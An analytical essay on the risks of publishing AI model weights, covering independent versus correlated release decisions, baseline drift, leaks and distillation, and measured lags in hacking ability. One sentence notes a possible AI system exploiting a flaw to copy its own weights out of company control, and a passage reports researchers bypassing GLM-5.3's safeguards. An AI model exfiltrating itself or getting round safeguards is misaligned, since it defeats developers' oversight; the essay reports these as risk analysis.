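Companies don't act only for the common good. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, Birch published because it had little revenue to lose, whatever it thought about safety. A commenter on the forum post points out that the argument for the curse no longer follows if the parties want different things. The basic formula still works because it depends only on how likely each developer is to publish, not on why. But sharing evidence about risk would do less to dissuade a company that publishes for money.

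The number of developers able to make a model of a given capability also starts small and then grows. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it may have been the only company that could have published a model so good at hacking. A calculation that assumed ten such developers would have greatly overstated the immediate risk. That assumption becomes more realistic as others catch up, so a developer that withholds its weights may only be delaying public access.

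Governments can reduce the number of independent decisions. Of the seven developers that most clearly release their best models, three are Chinese, three are American and one is French. If each of the seven had a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one release would be 52%. If the three governments decided instead, each with a 10% chance of allowing a release, the chance would be 27%. Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws moves the curse from developers to countries, because the most permissive country then decides. Even so, leaving the decision to governments would roughly halve the risk in this example.

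Finally, a release may do good, as GLM-5.2's release did when it helped Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems. When a release would do more good than harm, having many independent developers protects the public against one company's excessive caution. In the model, a single decision-maker would withhold about one in six beneficial releases. The curse is therefore an argument for restraint only near the level of ability where a release could plausibly do great harm.

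### What happens when developers decide alike

The 65% figure applies if ten developers decide independently. But they read the same research, face some of the same laws and react to one another's products. In the next table, each developer's chance of publishing stays at 10%, and only how closely their decisions are linked changes.

| How ten developers decide | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
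| Independently | 65% |
| In a shared climate: usually cautious, sometimes permissive | 35% |
| In two groups, each of which acts as one | 19% |
| All together | 10% |

In the second row, the climate is cautious 80% of the time, perhaps because of a recent accident, and each developer then has a 2% chance of publishing. In the other 20%, the climate is permissive and the chance is 42%. The average chance is still 10%, but most releases are now concentrated in the permissive periods.

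In every row, an average of one developer in ten publishes its weights. Linking the developers' decisions makes it less likely that any of them publishes, but more likely that several do. If all ten decided together, there would be a 90% chance that none published and a 10% chance that all ten did.

Developers' errors can also be linked. If five developers rely on the same flawed test for biological risk, they will tend to make the same mistake about a model. If half of the variance in their errors in the earlier example came from such shared sources, the chance that at least one publishes a harmful model would fall from 58% to about 41%. But developers that share a mistake can't correct one another, and a vote among them would be less reliable.

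A company might also publish its weights because its rivals are withholding theirs and it wants to stand out. If exactly one of ten developers published each time, and each was equally likely to be the one, each would have a 10% chance of publishing, but a release would be certain.

The cluster of Western releases in late 2026 suggests that developers are more likely to imitate each other than to do the opposite. If a model were very dangerous, they also seem more likely to share the same caution than to try to be the only company publishing. The calculation that treats their decisions as independent therefore probably overstates the risk, but even if most developers followed each other closely, that would offer little protection against one that ignored the others.

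### How one release makes the next easier

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next marginal-risk test, as the Chinese models did when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss. Successive developers can therefore pass the same test with increasingly dangerous models.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, and each newly published model raises that share by five percentage points.

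| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the best open model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sixth | 40% | 5 points | 30 points |

A developer that allowed a gain of up to five points over existing models could approve all six releases. By the sixth, novices would succeed four times as often as they did without AI. If the developer instead allowed a gain of at most ten points over the success rate without AI, it would have to withhold the third model.

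The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this drift to a frog not noticing that its water is slowly coming to the boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. It calls a policy of comparing each open release with the last one a "slippery slope", and recommends using people without AI help as the baseline instead.

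Meta uses both kinds of baseline in version 2 of its framework. In its hacking scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack would be much cheaper or faster than without frontier AI. Meta also runs uplift studies, which compare a group using the new model with a control group that can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. As those existing models improve, the control group will do better, and the new model will appear to add less.

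OpenAI also considers the risk from rival models when it judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It recognises that a rival could release a highly dangerous system with weaker safeguards, and promises to keep its own stronger than that rival's. This promise may require very little if the rival has published its model's weights, because users can then remove most of that model's safeguards.

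A baseline without AI has a drawback too, because once somebody has published the sixth model in the table, withholding a model like the third deprives people of its benefits and prevents almost no harm. The marginal-risk test sensibly allows release in that situation, but it also let developers get there in small steps. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold for release, but don't say whether the threshold should then become stricter or looser. A fixed upper limit would stop the drift only if every capable developer kept to it.

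Releasing a model's weights also allows more people to release versions of it. Suppose a thousand skilled people download a model, and each has a 1% chance of posting a version without its safeguards. At least one of them will almost certainly do it. A developer that publishes weights should therefore expect an unprotected version to appear, even if nearly everyone who downloads the model is responsible.

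### Leaks, theft and copying

A model's weights can also become public against its developer's wishes. That happened to Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

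Both companies had given their weights to outsiders before the leaks. If a hundred organisations hold a copy, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 63%. Sharing weights with vetted partners is therefore much riskier than letting them use a hosted model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of a model by an intruder, and none seems to have come to light since. This is only limited reassurance, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. It would also have little reason to publish the weights, so a theft might give the model to one dangerous user without making it available to everyone.

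The same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Thieves would also not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to be careful. Meta also lists the possibility, which it can't yet test well, that an AI system could exploit a security flaw to copy its own weights out of the company's control.

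In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used details from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. They reportedly used the model without permission, but Fortune doesn't mention stolen weights.

Rivals can also obtain some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. At least three of the six publish the weights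 of their best models. If the agencies are right, the public can already download models with some of the abilities of American models whose weights were never released.

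## How long withholding delays public access

People can download a given level of ability as soon as any one developer has both reached it and published the weights. For each developer i, let c<sub>i</sub> be the date it reaches that level and d<sub>i</sub> its release delay, the time it then waits before publishing. The level becomes downloadable on the date

T = min (c<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>i</sub>),

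which is the earliest of these sums over all developers. A developer that never publishes has an infinite delay and can't set the date.

Suppose that Alder, Birch, Cedar and a fourth invented company, Damson, all eventually build a model at the same level.

| Company | Reaches the level | Release delay | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 January | Never publishes | – |
| Birch | 1 May | Two weeks | 15 May |
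| Cedar | 1 July | One year | 1 July of the next year |
| Damson | 1 August | None | 1 August |

A model at this level first becomes downloadable on 15 May, when Birch publishes its weights. Alder could have published on 1 January, so its decision to withhold delayed public access by four and a half months. Cedar's long delay did not affect that date. If Birch had also withheld its weights, the public would have waited until 1 August for Damson's. Damson publishes faster than Birch once it has a model, but it reaches the level too late to publish first.

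### Measurements on general tests

If Alder offers its model as a hosted service on 1 January, those four and a half months are the release lag. Raschka measures the lag using an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available hosted model that scored at least as high, then counts the days from the hosted model's release until the open weights were published.

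| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Most of the wait for Moonshot AI's models was time the company needed to catch up. Moonshot took 84 days to launch Kimi K3 as a hosted service and another 11 to release the weights, for a total of 95. For K3.1 Pro, the two periods were 52 and 12 days.

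Anyone could already download the stronger K3.1 Pro, so Ergo's 175 days measure how far American open-weight models trail, not how long the public waited.

The lag at release can also understate the wait for some levels of ability. When K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. But Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score of 323 on 9 June, and Kimi K3 fell short of that score in July. Unless another open-weight model reached it before K3.1 Pro, the public waited 148 days for that level. Because open-weight models improve in jumps, one release can end waits of very different lengths.

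Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual models' scores are less certain than this average. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, is 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

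Mozilla calculated a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from METR's data on task length. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then calculates the length at which a model fails half the time. Mozilla found that the best hosted models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could.

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the newest hosted model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a hosted model released 3.4 months earlier, but the newly released Claude Fable 5 scored 60. If hosted models improve in larger jumps, defenders have to prepare for a larger increase in capability in the same number of months.

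### The lag in hacking and biology

General indexes may misstate the lag in dangerous abilities because an average over coding, science and office work can hide a large gap in one skill. Developers can also train models for well-known public tests, sometimes unintentionally. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

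*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK government's AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the model did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

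The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so a general test would have overstated the hacking lag.

Two other measurements come from outside government. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a study that applied METR's task-length method to hacking, using time estimates from ten security professionals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its findings, reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own hacking index.

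| Who measured | Open-weight model | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Study in *Import AI 452* | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI treats the result on simulated networks as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks to test on. The simulated networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

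Kimi K3 shows how a general index can make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is at hacking. It was about three months behind on Raschka's index. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

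GLM-5.3 came closer a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Their finding is compatible with Epoch AI's longer lag, because GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less well.

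A model that lags the frontier can still appeal to attackers if it is cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was clearly the weaker attacker, but about 70 attempts with it would cost as much as one with Opus.

No government seems to have published a measurement of the lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this is little evidence of how much it knows. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss give a rough idea of the lag. Every open-weight model tested did worse than o3 at laboratory troubleshooting, although o3 had been public for nearly four months. The lag in that skill was therefore longer than that, but nobody has published enough to show what it is now.

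All of these figures start from the day a hosted model became available or was announced. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true time between a model's existence and a downloadable equivalent is longer, but only the developers can use that extra time. For models like Mythos Preview, counting from the public release also leaves out the two months when only selected defenders had access.

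### What shortens and lengthens the lag

Moonshot AI currently releases the most capable models that anyone can download, so anything that slows Moonshot lengthens the public's wait for better ones. Computing power is the most obvious limit. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Just Security also puts China's average lag behind the United States since 2023 at seven months. American limits on chip sales help maintain that lag. So does secrecy about training methods, because rivals have to rediscover what the leading developers don't publish.

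However, the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1/86 of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took far less computing. Published research accounts for part of the reduction, since Chinese and American developers build on each other's papers.

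Distillation probably accounts for some of the rest. It also means the dates in the formula aren't independent, because Birch can reach the level sooner if Alder sells access to its model. Alder could prevent this by keeping the model off the market, but it would then earn nothing from it.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

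Some of the requests asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. A model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. Other requests had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use those grades to reward its own model during training. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

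TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* mentions that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee earlier that month. By September, Anthropic's accusations had grown to cover seven Chinese developers, with 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US security agencies made their own accusations that month and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

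China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own efforts, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened to retaliate against any action taken on the pretext of distillation. A Chinese industry researcher interviewed in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) thought Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

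Both sides accept that distillation has legitimate uses. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. LawAI, a legal research group, quotes the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, describing its legitimate use as a "vital part" of making open models. The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of use, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

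Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter limits on chip sales. It says it traced accounts to particular developers using internet addresses, payment details and other records that outsiders can't check. The agencies' advisory makes it more credible that large campaigns took place. It is much less clear how much they shortened the lag, because the number of answers collected doesn't show how much a model improved by training on them. Distillers also need chips to train on the answers they collect, so Anthropic argues that chip limits slow copying as well as independent work.

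In October Anthropic announced that it had made distillation much harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. The new measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases.

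Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Distillers can also still train on Claude's final answers or use another company's model. If copying Claude's reasoning was a main cause of the short lag, open-weight models trained after October should take longer to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released only eleven days after the announcement, and Moonshot had probably finished most of its training by the announcement, so the Chinese releases of early 2027 will be a better test.

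### Forecasts of the gap

In June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models and could soon match Mythos at hacking (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Five to seven months after Mythos Preview would have been September to November. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so if Fasano and colleagues are right about that model, open weights arrived slightly sooner than Strait's estimate implied.

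Distilling American models doesn't rule out a Chinese lead, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also develop methods of their own. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" because they distil American models, a claim that would be true of a company that only copied.

Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap is shrinking. The length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for hosted models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag instead rose from about three months in October 2025 to four by May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening.

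AISI declines to predict whether the gap will change, and warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that hosted models made in April 2026. The safest guess is that the general lag will stay between two and six months over the next year, as it did for all five of Raschka's models despite large changes in who was publishing. A Chinese security assessment before release, or a serious shortage of chips, could lengthen it beyond six months.

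### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI says the lag gives defenders who can use the best hosted models time to prepare. Software companies have already used this time. By Anthropic's count, organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

Defenders need time to repair flaws and install updates, as well as to find the flaws. Suppose a company that makes hospital software has 120 days before an open-weight model can find the same flaws. The company needs 20 days to find them and 40 to write and test the repairs. Its slowest customers take another 90 days to install the update, which leaves them exposed for 30 days. With a lag of 180 days, every hospital would have installed the update 30 days before an open-weight model could find the flaws. These figures are invented, but in practice too, the slowest customers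 often determine how long a lag is needed.

Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use these changes to identify the repaired flaws and build working attacks for six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and would have needed only one click from a victim. Companies therefore have to install repairs on people's machines sooner after publishing them, as well as use the months before an open release to find flaws.

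The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, depending on who has to fix the flaw. Delangue's argument works best where one organisation can repair a flaw for everybody, such as a browser company that can protect most of its users with one automatic update. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its staff can't take out of service.

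In biology, the most practical step is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need to buy pieces of its genetic material, and suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and ask who the customer is. Many suppliers already do this, but in many countries no law requires it, and a buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier can install screening software in a few months, but a government can seldom pass a law covering every supplier in that time, and countries would need much longer to agree on one. Screening also works less well against new designs that don't resemble known pathogens.

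Other institutions can prepare in similar ways. Banks can plan for more convincing fraud, hospitals can practise working without their computers, and regulators can decide in advance who would respond to an attack. They could do most of this without knowing which model will cause the trouble, so they can start before a hosted model shows a new ability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that as more developers become able to build a capable model, it gets harder to keep the ability away from everyone who might misuse it, and that attempts to do so also block good uses. The paper therefore urges governments and companies to reduce the harm that a widely available ability can do, by making misuse harder, defending against it and repairing the damage afterwards. By this argument, withholding weights is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, but the benefit is limited to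 what they accomplish before the delay ends.

The argument is weaker for harms whose defences take longer to put in place than the lag lasts. Dario Amodei's example was an engineered pandemic, and experience with Covid-19 supports his view that a defence would come too slowly. Even in one of the fastest vaccine development efforts in history, eleven months passed between scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and regulators authorising the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That is longer than any lag in the tables above, and manufacturers then needed many more months to supply most of the world. Better air filtration and stocks of protective masks would help against a new virus, but governments would have to pay for them years before any model made the threat visible.
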